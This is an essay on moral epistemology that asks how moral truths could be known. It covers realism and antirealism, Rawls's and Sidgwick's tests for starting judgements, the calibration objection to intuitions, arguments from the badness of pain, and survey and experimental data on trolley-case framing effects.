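# How moral truths could be discovered, and whether an alien could discover them too

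## What moral inquiry looks for and why it is hard to check

Moral inquiry is the attempt to find out which moral claims are true, such as whether torture is always wrong or what parents owe their children. Moral epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how anyone could know such things, or at least have good grounds for believing them. Most people make moral judgements every day and have no serious doubt about a few of them, yet it is not obvious where moral knowledge would come from. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology*, people do not seem to perceive that an act is wrong the way they perceive a screen in front of them, or to know it just by understanding the words, the way they know that all roosters are male.

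Moral judgements are also hard to check in practice. Someone who doubts a thermometer can put it in melting ice, or compare it with a second thermometer that works on a different principle. A column of mercury and an electrical sensor have no common reason to err in the same direction, so their agreement reduces the doubt. Someone who doubts a moral judgement has no such independent check. They can ask whether it fits their other judgements, or whether other people share it, but both checks only compare moral judgements with each other. Ralph Wedgwood, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral epistemology* (2012), also finds it puzzling that people seldom defer to others on moral questions as they defer to experts on ordinary facts.

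Critics have raised this objection against every part of philosophy that relies on intuitions. A person has an intuition when a claim seems true to them before they have argued for it. The critics argue that since nobody can calibrate intuitions, nobody can rule out that quirks of the human mind have deeply distorted the theories philosophers build on them. Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* lists Robert Cummins, Jonathan Weinberg and Avner Baz among these critics.

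The contrast with science is not quite as clean as the thermometer suggests. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, points out that scientists' confidence in their observations depends partly on how persuasively a theory explains some of them away as noise, while their confidence in the theory depends on the observations. Prediction keeps this from being circular, because a measurement nobody has yet taken can contradict the theory. A moral theory also has implications for new cases, but they can be checked only against people's judgements about those cases. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, which defends adjusting judgements and principles until they fit, replies that critics who complain that the procedure fails to settle which theory to choose are assuming some standard independent of judgement. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks moral philosophers have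 overlooked a better method, but it leaves open whether the method they have is any good.

### Moral claims and the facts beneath them

A moral claim is about what is right or wrong, good or bad, just or unjust, or what someone ought to do. The boundary is vague, and some philosophers include every claim that uses words like "good" and "ought", while others include only claims about rights and what people owe each other. The cases that matter here clearly count as moral on either view.

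Many moral claims rest on factual ones, and some moral disagreements are about the facts. Suppose two anglers disagree about whether it is wrong to leave a caught fish to suffocate on the deck. Both think it wrong to cause pain for no good reason, but one believes that fish feel nothing. If they came to agree that fish feel pain, the dispute would be over, but reaching that agreement could take them a long time. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey that 1,785 academic philosophers completed in autumn 2020. Of those who answered a question about which creatures are conscious, 65.3% accepted or leaned towards the view that some fish are, and 14.7% rejected or leaned against it. For flies, the figures were 34.5% and 38.4%.

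Other disputes persist even when everyone agrees on the facts, as two invented cases show. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for five people on the track. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, there is no side track, and the bystander is standing next to a large man on a bridge over the line. The only way to stop the trolley is to push the man into its path, which will kill him and save the five. The cases stipulate these outcomes, and in both the choice is between one death and five.

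In the survey, 63.4% of philosophers said that one ought to turn the trolley and 13.3% said that one ought not. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the footbridge question as "pushing man off bridge will save five on track below, what ought one do?" To this, 22.0% said push and 56.0% said don't. Most of those who refused to push would still turn the trolley. So many philosophers see a moral difference between two acts with the same death toll, a sizeable minority see none, and neither side has a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

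Opinion on the switch case has also changed. Among philosophers who answered in both 2009 and 2020, the share in favour of turning the trolley fell from 74.8% to 67.4%, the largest shift Bourget and Chalmers found in that group on any question they asked both times. No new facts about the case had emerged. The respondents may have thought harder about it or followed a fashion, and we can't tell which from the figures.

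Some philosophers who believe in moral truth hold that moral disagreements are seldom fundamental, and that people who seem to disagree about principles mostly disagree about facts. The footbridge case is a problem for this view, though its defenders can reply that respondents privately disbelieve the story and doubt that a push would work. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), accept that some disagreements are fundamental and attribute them to the distorting effects of emotion and interest, or to people talking past each other.

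### What there would be to discover

Whether anyone could discover the right answer about the footbridge depends on what a right answer would be. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes towards them. Moral antirealism is the view that either no moral claim is true or moral truth depends on the attitudes of some agent or group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the core of realism more broadly, as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. It treats independence from human thought as a further condition that some accounts add.

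*Non-naturalist realists* hold that moral facts are a distinct kind of fact that no natural science describes. Schechter describes a strong version of this view in *Five Kinds of Epistemic Arguments Against Robust Moral Realism*. On this version, moral claims purport to represent facts, and some things do have moral properties. The fundamental moral facts do not depend on human minds, language or social practices, and they do not reduce to natural facts. People could have been largely wrong about these facts but are not, and many of their moral beliefs are justified. The claim of independence covers only the fundamental moral facts. Whether a remark would wound someone depends on what words mean in a community, but on this view the wrongness of gratuitous harm does not.

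For a non-naturalist, discovering a moral truth means coming to believe something that was already true, much as a mathematician does with a theorem. The drawback is that, on this view, moral facts cause nothing. If pushing the man is wrong, its wrongness does not affect the bystander's brain, so something else has to explain why the bystander believes it is wrong.

*Naturalist realists* hold that moral facts are natural facts. G. E. Moore argued against this in 1903. He said that for any natural property, such as being pleasant, it always makes sense to ask whether the things that have it are really good, whereas nobody who understands the word "triangle" can wonder whether triangles have three sides. Naturalists reply that the same test would wrongly have ruled out water being H2O, since a competent speaker could once have wondered whether it was. Goodness might likewise turn out to be,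 for instance, whatever satisfies the desires that people want to have, even though no one could learn this from the meaning of the word.

If moral facts are natural facts, discovering them would be more like chemistry, and they could have effects. Nicholas Sturgeon, who defended this kind of view, argued that Hitler's depravity helps explain his actions. This gives naturalists some hope of finding ordinary evidence for moral facts. But an investigator who measures how far an act satisfies certain desires must first show that satisfying them is what goodness is, and not merely something people care about.

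*Constructivists* hold that moral truth is whatever follows from a certain standpoint or procedure. One candidate is the agreement that fully rational, unbiased and well-informed people would reach, which contractarian theories use to ratify moral claims. Discovery means working out what the procedure yields, and a whole society can get it wrong, just as the people counting votes can announce the wrong winner even though the votes decide who won. The footbridge question becomes which rule such people would agree on for bystanders on bridges. A sceptic will ask who chose the conditions, because if "unbiased" already means giving every life equal weight, the conditions include a moral judgement from the start.

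*Error theorists* think that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts, but that there are no moral facts to find. On this view, moral claims are mistaken in the same way as claims about phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. The claim that pushing the man is wrong and the claim that one ought to push him are both false. An error theorist can still discover that someone's moral beliefs contradict each other or rest on bad information, but discarding the false beliefs would not leave that person with any true moral ones.

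Another group of antirealists, the expressivists or non-cognitivists, deny that moral sentences are meant to report facts at all. A. J. Ayer wrote in 1936 that to tell a thief he acted wrongly is to state only that he stole, and to show disapproval of it. Such attitudes can be more or less reasonable, but forming one is not discovering a moral fact.

In the 2020 survey, 62.1% of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26.1% towards antirealism. 1,024 respondents answered a more detailed question, which let them endorse more than one view. The last column counts those who endorsed only that view.

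| View | Accept or lean towards | That view alone |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 31.6% | 28.1% |
| Non-naturalism | 26.6% | 24.2% |
| Constructivism | 20.8% | 17.7% |
| Expressivism | 10.6% | 8.2% |
| Error theory | 5.3% | 3.9% |

A clear majority are realists, but the realists split almost evenly over what they would be finding. The figures need some care, because only 23% of the 7,685 philosophers whom Bourget and Chalmers invited completed the survey, and both the questions and the respondents lean towards English-language analytic philosophy. Adjusting for gender and specialisation lowers realism's share by about two percentage points. Some constructivists may also have called themselves realists, as the question about realism did not define the word. Bourget and Chalmers do not offer the results as a guide to the truth, because they think it unclear whether philosophy tends to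 converge on the truth.

### True, justified, reliably produced

A moral belief can be *true*, *justified* or *reliably produced* without being all three. It is true if things are as the believer takes them to be, justified if the believer has good grounds for it, and reliably produced if it comes from a process that tends to yield true beliefs.

Suppose a bystander at the switch tosses a coin to decide what to believe, and so comes to believe that one ought to turn the trolley. If one ought to, the belief is true, but the bystander has no grounds for it, and a coin toss is not a reliable guide to what one ought to do. Someone who grew up in a slave-owning society and trusted their teachers might have had grounds of a sort for the false belief that slavery was permissible.

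Philosophers disagree about how justification and reliability relate. On the traditional view, a justified believer must be able to call to mind the grounds for the belief. David Copp offers a counterexample based on how people recognize dollar bills. Most people who handle American money can recognize a dollar bill but could not begin to list the legal and economic conditions that make it one, and it seems absurd to deny that their beliefs are justified. Copp thinks the best of us have a similar moral sensitivity. When a gang burns a cat alive, they notice the cat's pain, see that it matters far more than the gang's enjoyment, conclude that the act is wrong and want to stop it. On his view, if that sensitivity reliably yields true beliefs, those beliefs are justified even if no one can explain how it does so.

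This may well be right about justification, but it gives little help to someone who wonders whether their own moral sensitivity is reliable. A person who is bad at recognising real money finds out when a shop or bank refuses a note, but there is no comparable check on moral sensitivity.

Schechter's account of reliability has the same gap. It requires only that the moral claims people believe, at least after reflection and discussion, be true considerably more often than chance would predict. This can be pictured as the human moral view being much closer to the true one than a view drawn at random from all the coherent possibilities. In support, he observes that people are broadly on the right track about many things, such as that suffering is bad. Few people would dispute this example, but it is itself a moral judgement, so it can't serve as an independent check on whether moral judgement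 is reliable.

Schechter concedes that the most pressing epistemic objection to non-naturalist realism is the difficulty of explaining why human moral beliefs would be reliable at all. He worries much less about arguments that realism would leave people without moral *knowledge*, strictly defined, since justified true belief would be good enough. That emphasis seems right. Careful inquirers can improve the grounds for their moral beliefs by their own efforts. Whether better grounds also bring more true beliefs depends on whether their initial judgements were roughly right, which is harder for them to find out on their own.

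### Why an alien makes a good test

The second thermometer was useful because it worked on a different principle, so its errors would have different causes. Other people are a poor substitute for this kind of independent check. Their differences in upbringing and culture help, but they share an evolutionary history and a basic brain design. If that history biased human moral judgement, it probably biased everyone's in the same way, and agreement among humans would not reveal the bias.

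An alien here means a reasoner that lives in the same world as us and has logic and science as good as ours, but has a different evolutionary history and possibly a different kind of mind. If it inquired into morality on its own and concluded that causing pointless suffering is wrong, human ancestry could hardly be the whole reason that the conclusion seems compelling. If it inquired just as carefully and found no reason to think so, we would have some reason to suspect that our judgement came from our own nature and was not a discovery.

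Neither inference is conclusive. Many theorists think that moral thought evolved because it promotes cooperation, and any species that lives in groups has to cooperate. An alien might therefore agree with us because the same pressure had shaped both of us, and our agreement would not show that either of us was right. An alien that disagreed might itself be mistaken, or might be unable to understand what suffering is like.

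In the trolley cases, an alien could work out the stopping distance, count the people on the track and agree with humans about who would die. It is much less clear that it would see a moral difference between turning a switch and pushing a man, as most philosophers do, especially if its ancestors never had hands. A non-naturalist will say that the difference either exists or doesn't, regardless of what the alien thinks. A constructivist will first ask whether the procedure that fixes moral truth draws on attitudes the alien lacks.

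We can't consult an alien, so we can only use reasoning to test whether one could discover moral truths. We take a step in human moral reasoning and ask whether it depends on facts and logic that any competent reasoner could obtain, or on a reaction that may belong only to creatures like us.

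## Choosing the judgements to start from

Anyone trying to work out what is right has to start from moral judgements they already make, and must first decide which ones to include. One option is to include them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains this permissive view on the grounds that intuitions are just opinions, and so are philosophical theories. But people often take back judgements they made in anger, in fear or out of self-interest, so philosophers have proposed filters to exclude such judgements.

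### Rawls's conditions

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the American philosopher John Rawls proposed a way to choose the starting judgements. He first described a competent moral judge, then picked out the judgements that such a person makes under good conditions.

A competent judge needs only normal intelligence, but must know ordinary facts about the world and the particular facts of the case. They follow evidence, look for reasons on both sides, are willing to reconsider, and try to allow for their own biases. They also understand the interests at stake, through experience or imagination, and consider each as carefully as if it were their own.

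Rawls avoided defining competent judges by their moral conclusions. He hoped to support moral principles by showing that they fit the verdicts of competent judges, and this support would be circular if judges had to accept the principles to count as competent. He also rejected the way ideologies tie competence to race or class.

Rawls's method works on judgements about cases, so applying it to the claim that people ought to keep their promises requires an example. Suppose Ana has promised to help her brother move house on Saturday afternoon, and on Friday a friend offers her a ticket to a concert at the same time. A neighbour judges that she ought to help her brother. Rawls set seven conditions that this judgement must meet to count as a considered judgement.

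| Rawls's condition | The neighbour's verdict |
|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for the verdict | Neither Ana nor her brother can punish the neighbour |
| The judge does not stand to gain from it | The neighbour does not want the ticket |
| The conflict is real, and preferably ordinary and not too difficult | Ana's dilemma is real and familiar |
| The judge has looked into the facts and heard everyone concerned | The neighbour has talked to both of them |
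| The judge feels certain | The neighbour has no doubts |
| Competent judges elsewhere and at other times agree about similar cases | They probably would |
| The judge did not get the verdict by consciously applying ethical principles | The neighbour simply thought that a promise is a promise |

The neighbour's rule of thumb does not break the last condition. Rawls allowed common-sense rules, such as his example that promises ought to be kept. He excluded only the systematic use of ethical principles, because nobody can honestly test a principle on verdicts they reached by applying it.

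The neighbour's verdict meets the 1951 standards, but a reader's verdict about Ana would not, because Ana is hypothetical to the reader. The trolley verdicts fail for the same reason, and they would also fail on agreement, because the philosophers in the 2020 survey were split over the footbridge case. Those standards would exclude much of the material that moral philosophers now argue about.

Rawls thought it unreasonable to trust a judgement that competent people dispute. That is sensible, but if an inquirer discards every disputed judgement at the start, agreement on the remaining ones is no evidence that competent people agree about morality in general, because the inquirer chose those judgements for being undisputed.

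Rawls also held that his method does not depend on what causes considered judgements, which might come from insight into moral facts or from emotional habits. In his view, whether ethics is objective depends only on whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between moral claims. A realist will want more, because competent judges could all follow an orderly method and accept its results without getting any closer to the truth.

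### Sidgwick's tests

Rawls's conditions apply to verdicts about cases. Henry Sidgwick's nineteenth-century *Methods of Ethics* set out four conditions for general claims that seem self-evident. The terms of the claim must be clear and precise. It must still seem self-evident after careful reflection. It must be consistent with whatever else the inquirer accepts as self-evident. And people who are as likely to be right as the inquirer must not deny it. Sidgwick thought that a claim that fully met all four conditions would be as certain as any claim can be, and that the premises of sound moral reasoning must at least come close to meeting them.

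The claim that people ought to keep their promises is a poor judgement to start from. It is unclear whether it covers a promise obtained by lying, or a promise to someone who has since died. After thinking about such cases, few people still find the bare rule obvious. The rule also conflicts with others. If Ana has promised to arrive at her brother's house on time and passes a car crash on the way, she can't both keep her promise and stay to help the injured. Nearly everyone accepts the rule in its short form, but they would begin to disagree once someone listed the exceptions.

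Sidgwick thought that the rules of common-sense morality fail in general. He wrote that none of them "even appears to have the characteristic of a scientific axiom" (quoted in Anthony Skelton, *Sidgwick's Philosophical Intuitions*).

The obvious way to repair the principle that people ought to keep their promises is to add "unless they have a strong enough reason not to". TheKEY result is consistent with everything and nobody will deny it, but only because it has almost no content. Sidgwick warned against "sham-axioms" of this kind, which seem certain because they are close to tautologies.

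So the verdict about Ana passes Rawls's filter, but the rule behind it fails Sidgwick's. These results are consistent, since people are often surer that a particular act is wrong than they are of any statement of why it is wrong.

### Why an intuition might count as evidence

A judgement can pass a filter and still not be evidence of anything. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who wrote on ethics in the 1930s, argued that some moral claims need no further evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of his main examples was the claim that one has a *prima facie* duty to keep one's promises, a duty that holds unless a stronger one overrides it. At the car crash, Ana has a *prima facie* duty to keep her promise and a stronger one to help the injured. Ross's claim has more content than the sham axiom because it implies that a promise always counts for something, but Ana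 cannot use it to work out which duty is stronger.

Ross thought that understanding a self-evident moral claim justifies believing it, at least in the best people. Robert Audi, a contemporary defender of his approach, requires *adequate* understanding, which may take long reflection. He also allows that someone could understand a self-evident claim and still not believe it. This explains how a claim could be self-evident although intelligent people reject it, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a defender can always say that a critic has not yet understood the claim adequately.

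Audi also holds that an intuition does not rest on other beliefs. Rettig (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, illustrates why philosophers want such beliefs. Someone might believe that war is impermissible because killing is wrong. If asked why killing is wrong, they can give another reason, and then another, but they eventually have to stop, and an intuition could be the belief they stop at. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a sceptic about moral knowledge, objects that this is dogmatism. He thinks people who claim a special faculty for seeing basic moral truths are only insisting on their favourite beliefs.

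Michael Huemer makes a weaker claim for intuitions. His principle, which philosophers call phenomenal conservatism, is that inquiry "proceeds by assuming things are the way they appear", until there is evidence to the contrary. If I see a glass of water on the table, I have some justification for believing it is there. If my hand passes through it, I should reconsider. Likewise, if it seems to the neighbour that Ana ought to help her brother, the neighbour has some justification for believing it.

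The principle gives even a slave-owner to whom slavery seemed permissible some initial justification for believing that it was. Huemer can answer that slave-owners had plenty of evidence against this belief, starting with the testimony of the people they enslaved. But the glass example works because we can check sight against touch, and it is hard to say what would provide a similar check in ethics.

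Rettig would not count considered judgements as intuitions. On his account, a considered judgement rests from the outset on background beliefs about its own reliability, such as the neighbour's belief that they were calm and well informed. This fits Rawls's conditions well, but it does not explain why calm, informed and sympathetic people should be better at finding moral truths. Rawls could point out that intelligence and open-mindedness help in every kind of inquiry, but all he said about sympathy was that people believe it is necessary for fair decisions.

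### The calibration objection

Cummins, one of the critics who say that nobody can calibrate intuitions, compares them with a telescope. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his critics could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced them. The proper response was to point it at objects whose size and shape people already knew. Cummins argues that nobody can check moral intuitions this way. The known answers could not come from other intuitions, even those of experts, because these need checking too. They could not come from cases on which everyone agrees either, because then the test would be pointless. They would have to come from a complete moral theory supported by something other than intuitions, and anyone who had such a theory would no longer need intuitions.

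Irikefe replies that eyesight would fail the same test. An eye specialist checks a patient's vision with a printed chart, but has to look at the chart too. Anyone who checked the specialist's eyes had to use their own, so the series must end with someone whose eyes nobody has checked. Memory would also fail. A man can check his memory of a holiday against his diary, but he has to remember writing the diary and trying to be accurate.

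I think the reply succeeds against the demand for a complete outside check, but it does not show that intuition is as trustworthy as perception. The reason, which Irikefe takes from Brian Weatherson, is that people can check one kind of perception against another, such as sight against touch, but it is hard to see how to divide intuition into kinds that could check each other. Irikefe answers that touch is uncertified too. That is true, but the agreement of sight and touch still gives some reason to trust them, as it did with the two thermometers.

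Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues propose a more modest test. An investigator checks the instrument on part of its range, then uses the results and an account of how it works to extrapolate to the rest. Galileo similarly tested the telescope on towers before turning it to the sky. His opponent Martin Horky challenged this extrapolation, since a telescope might not work the same way on things in the heavens as on things on earth.

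Irikefe suggests starting from everyday judgements, such as that an act was kind or cruel. He argues that people use the same ability to judge philosophers' examples, provided that the events described could easily happen. Ana's dilemma meets this condition, unlike stories about people who split in two. His argument is useful to someone who trusts easy moral judgements and wonders how far to trust harder ones, but not to someone who doubts the easy ones too.

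### Whether wrongness explains anything

Gilbert Harman gave a reason to doubt even the easy judgements in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." A passer-by turns a corner, sees a gang setting fire to a cat, and thinks that what they are doing is wrong. To explain the physicist's thought, we have to mention the proton, because it made the trail. To explain the passer-by's thought, we need only mention the burning cat and the passer-by's upbringing and feelings about cruelty. Adding that the act really was wrong seems to explain nothing more. Harman concluded that the physicist's observation is evidence for protons in a way that the passer-by's is not evidence for moral facts.

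Nicholas Sturgeon replied by asking what the passer-by would have thought if the act had not been wrong. Something else about the scene would then have had to be different. The cat might already have been dead, for instance, and the gang might have been disposing of the body. The passer-by would not have condemned them for that, so the wrongness does seem to make a difference to what people believe. Sturgeon added that the physicist needs background theory to infer a proton from a trail, so the passer-by should be allowed to assume some ethics.

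Sturgeon is right that we can't remove the wrongness from the scene without changing something else. But people with false moral views can pass his test too. A man who believes that women should not travel alone can say that he would not have objected to his neighbour's journey if it had not been wrong, because her brother would then have been with her. Since he and the passer-by both pass, the test can't show which of them has detected a moral fact.

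Another reply is that Harman's argument may also rule out things we have good reason to accept. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, points out that colours, numbers and the norms of good reasoning are also hard to place in our best explanations. Harman himself relies on one such norm, that we should believe in the things that best explain what we observe. If that norm can hold without explaining anything, perhaps moral norms can too. Non-naturalists need some answer of this kind because they already accept that moral facts cause nothing, while naturalists can rely on Sturgeon's reply.

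### The argument from the experience of pain

Some philosophers try to get round these difficulties by finding a moral fact that people can observe directly. Their candidate is the badness of their own pain, along with the goodness of their own pleasure. Sinhababu would give up every other moral starting point, for these reasons:

1. When two people disagree about a moral question, at least one of them is mistaken.
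2. People disagree widely about fundamental moral questions, so moral error is widespread. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women, and Homer treats it as a minor event in a happy ending.
3. Where error is widespread, we should keep only the beliefs that come from a reliable process.
4. Ordinary moral intuition produced most of our moral beliefs, and therefore much of the error, so it is not reliable.
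5. Looking inward to see what an experience is like is a reliable process, with occasional mistakes.
6. Someone who attends to the experience of seeing a lemon notices that it is bright. Someone who attends to a pleasure notices that it is good, and someone who attends to a pain notices that it is bad.
7. We should therefore keep these beliefs and whatever follows from them, and suspend judgement about the rest.

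Sharon Rawlette reaches the same starting point by a different argument. In *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, written under her earlier name (Hewitt 2008), she argues that all unpleasant experiences share a felt quality, and that "badness" is the only accurate word for it. In her view, people get their concept of intrinsic badness from feeling this quality, much as they get the concept of red from seeing red. It follows from the concept that any experience with this quality is intrinsically bad, whatever anyone thinks about it.

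Antirealists reply that pain is bad only because we react against it. Christine Korsgaard observes that pain is less horrible for someone who can stop fighting it, although the sensations stay the same. Patients on morphine often report that they can still feel the pain but no longer mind it. Hewitt takes such reports to show that pain normally has two parts, the sensation of injury and the unpleasantness, and that the drug removes the unpleasantness. Sharon Street objects that if the badness lies in the reaction, it depends on our attitudes. Hewitt answers that the reaction is itself a feeling, which is bad because of how it feels and not because of a further reaction.

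This seems to me a good answer to Street, but it doesn't explain how we get from knowing that something feels bad to knowing that it *is* bad. Joe Carlsmith raises this problem against non-naturalists. If the value of pleasure is something beyond the pleasure itself, then being directly aware of the pleasure does not explain how anyone knows about the value. Sinhababu avoids this by proposing that goodness *is* pleasure, in the way that water is H2O. But people drank water for thousands of years without knowing that it contained hydrogen, and he concedes that identity alone does not guarantee that introspection will reveal goodness as such. He therefore adds a theory on which moral feelings represent whatever shares their pleasant or unpleasant character, so that horror at a war accurately represents the suffering in it. He outlines this theory but leaves its defence for another occasion.

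The step from "this feels bad to me" to "pain is bad whoever has it" raises a separate problem. Sinhababu argues that if my experience of a lemon is bright, anyone who has exactly the same experience has a bright one too, because identical experiences have identical intrinsic properties. By the same reasoning, if my pain is intrinsically bad, an identical pain in someone else is equally bad. He adds that I can't feel the pleasures I'll have next year either, and that doesn't make me doubt their value.

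The inference is valid, but "bad" could mean either that the pain is bad for the person who has it or that it gives everyone a reason to stop it. If I learn by looking inward only that my pain is bad for me, I can conclude only that your pain is bad for you. An egoist, who thinks that each person has reason to care only about their own good, can accept that without changing their view.

Hewitt offers two arguments for the stronger reading. The first is that when we are in pain, we feel that anyone who could help ought to, not merely that we ourselves have a reason to get rid of it. She admits that people may differ about this, and that the theories they already hold may influence what they find. The second is that the felt badness contains no reference to any particular person, so nothing in it confines the reason to the sufferer. I doubt that this is enough, because the feeling doesn't refer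 to everyone either, and it may leave open who has a reason to act.

The missing step could be the principle that one person's suffering matters as much as another's. This is very plausible, and Sidgwick proposed something close to it as one of his axioms, but it is a moral judgement that nobody learns by attending to their own pain. So the badness of pain looks like an excellent judgement to start from, at least for creatures that feel pain, but it can't be the only one.

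### Cases or principles

Sinhababu and Hewitt both end up with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Fanselow (2011), in *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification*, quotes Harman's version of a well-known objection, in which a doctor could save five dying patients by cutting up a healthy sixth person and sharing out his organs. Almost everyone who hears the story thinks this would be wrong. Someone who starts from judgements about cases therefore has evidence against utilitarianism from the beginning, unlike someone who starts only from the badness of pain. Sinhababu expects the moral truth to feel wrong to most people and does not count that feeling as evidence against utilitarianism.

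Fanselow also points out that the transplant verdict refutes utilitarianism only with a further premise. That premise can't be that a theory fails whenever it conflicts with an intuition, because people's intuitions conflict with each other, so no theory could respect them all.

One reason to start from cases is that people are often most confident in their judgements about them, as with Ana. Verdicts about new cases are also the closest thing ethics has to observations, because they can surprise the person who gives them and contradict a theory that person had thought was right. But verdicts about cases depend on how the story is told, and experiments have found that they can change with its wording.

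One advantage of general principles is that nobody tailors them to the sympathetic figure in a particular story. People can also use them to correct their verdicts about cases. Rawls noticed that people who blame someone for a trait that person could not have changed often withdraw the blame when someone reminds them of the rule against it. But it is hard to find principles that are both informative and secure, as the claim about promises showed.

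The two approaches are hard to distinguish in practice. Skelton (2010), in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, reports that Rawls and Peter Singer disagreed about which one Sidgwick used. Rawls thought Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism by showing how well it fits common-sense morality, while Singer thought he argued from self-evident principles. In his later work, Rawls accepted considered judgements at every level of generality, from single cases to abstract principles.

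I can't see a good reason to exclude either kind in advance. An inquirer who admits both will have the transplant verdict on the list, and perhaps the principle that everyone's suffering matters equally. If the two conflict, it would help to know which one people are more likely to keep when the question is worded differently.

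## Testing whether a judgement survives irrelevant changes

A simple way to test a judgement is to change something morally irrelevant about the question and see whether the answer changes. Suppose someone thinks that turning the trolley is wrong when the act is described as killing one person, but right when the same act is described as saving five. At least one of those answers is mistaken, even if we don't know which. The test therefore avoids part of Cummins's objection about the telescope, because it can reveal an error without known answers to compare with.

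A change of judgement like this is called a framing effect. To recognise one, we must first judge that the change in the question is irrelevant, which is itself a moral judgement. Sometimes that judgement is safe, as when the trolley story is told in a Scottish accent, an example from Demaree-Cotton's *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2014). Other cases are less clear. *Wording effects in moral judgments* reports that people are readier to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy, but those words differ in meaning, so different answers may be reasonable.

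Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) used a story about a man who can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 53% thought the man was obliged to shoot when he was named Jim, but only 19% did when he was "you". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a framing effect, since readers know much more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's.

### What changes in wording and order do

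Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, varied both the wording and the order of a set of dilemmas. People were more likely to agree with turning the trolley when the question was worded as saving the five than as killing the one, although everyone knew that five would live and one would die. Order affected the answers in one series of dilemmas, all of a single kind, but had no major effect in two other series. Petrinovich and O'Neill concluded that the effects "were not always large nor did they always appear".

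Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel argue in *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) that order affects judgements only of acts that people normally accept, and only when the case comes straight after one in which the act seems unacceptable. In their experiment, 32% of participants said the trolley should not be turned when they began with the most acceptable case, and 68% said so when they began with the least acceptable. For pushing the man off the bridge, the figures were 76% and 80%. Each group had only 25 people, so the percentages are imprecise.

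Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, ran a much larger experiment on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each respondent judged the switch case and either a "push" case, in which someone shoves a hiker into the trolley's path, or a "drop" case, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor into the trolley's path. Respondents rated each act from 1 (extremely good) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (extremely bad).

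| Act | Average rating when judged first | Average rating when judged second | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

On average, people who started with the switch case rated turning the trolley as slightly good, while people who had just judged a push or a drop rated it as slightly bad. The order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When the switch came first, 24% of people gave it the same rating as the push, compared with 45% when the push came first.

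Some of this could be learning. Someone who has just thought about pushing a man to his death may notice that turning the switch also kills an innocent person, and may have good reason to think worse of it. But respondents who had known both cases for years shifted too, and learning is a weak explanation for their shift.

The same respondents answered a version of a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme will save 200 of them. The other has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Half of the respondents instead read about the same programmes in terms of how many people would die. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when they read about people saved, and 79% when they read about deaths. Among the other respondents, 43% and 83% did.

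One could defend these answers by reading "200 people will be saved" as *at least* 200, which would make the safe programme more attractive in that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect whenever people read it. But when respondents went on to a similar problem in the opposite wording, their answers stayed closer to those the first wording had encouraged.

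*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments that described the same moral options in positive or negative terms, with 49,564 participants in total. In experiments where different people read the two versions, their answers differed on average by half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). If opinion is evenly balanced overall, roughly 60% of people would give a particular answer after reading one version and 40% after reading the other.

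The true effect is probably smaller. Many of the published results fell just inside the threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that weaker results had gone unpublished. When McDonald and colleagues adjusted for this, the average fell to 0.22, or roughly 55% against 45%. Nearly half of the effects also came from the disease problem in its original form, which asks people which programme they favour, not which is morally right. Demaree-Cotton left that problem out of her own survey of the evidence for this reason.

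### How much error a framing effect reveals

Suppose that 100 people judge the switch case in two different wordings, and that their first answer doesn't influence their second. Twenty of them give opposite answers. One answer in each of those 20 pairs must be wrong, so at most 180 of the 200 answers are right, which is 90%. In general, if a fraction *f* of people give opposite answers, the group's average accuracy over the two wordings is at most 1 − *f*/2.

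This is only an upper limit, because a stable judgement can still be false. Many slave-owners, for example, would presumably have defended slavery whatever the wording of the question. If the 80 people who never changed their minds were all wrong, only 20 of the 200 answers would be right.

The calculation assumes that the question has exactly one right answer, which is the same under both wordings. Realists will usually accept this, and so will constructivists if their procedure gives a verdict on the case. Someone who thinks moral truth depends on each person's attitudes at the time could say that both answers were true when the person gave them. Expressivists don't think either answer states a fact, but Demaree-Cotton notes that such antirealists can still object to forming moral attitudes in a way that depends on wording.

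The assumption also fails if neither option is better. Both programmes in the disease problem save 200 people on average, so a reasonable person might be indifferent between them. If that person has to pick one, and picks differently because the wording changed, neither choice is a mistake. The largest framing effects come from this problem, where it is unusually doubtful that there is one right answer.

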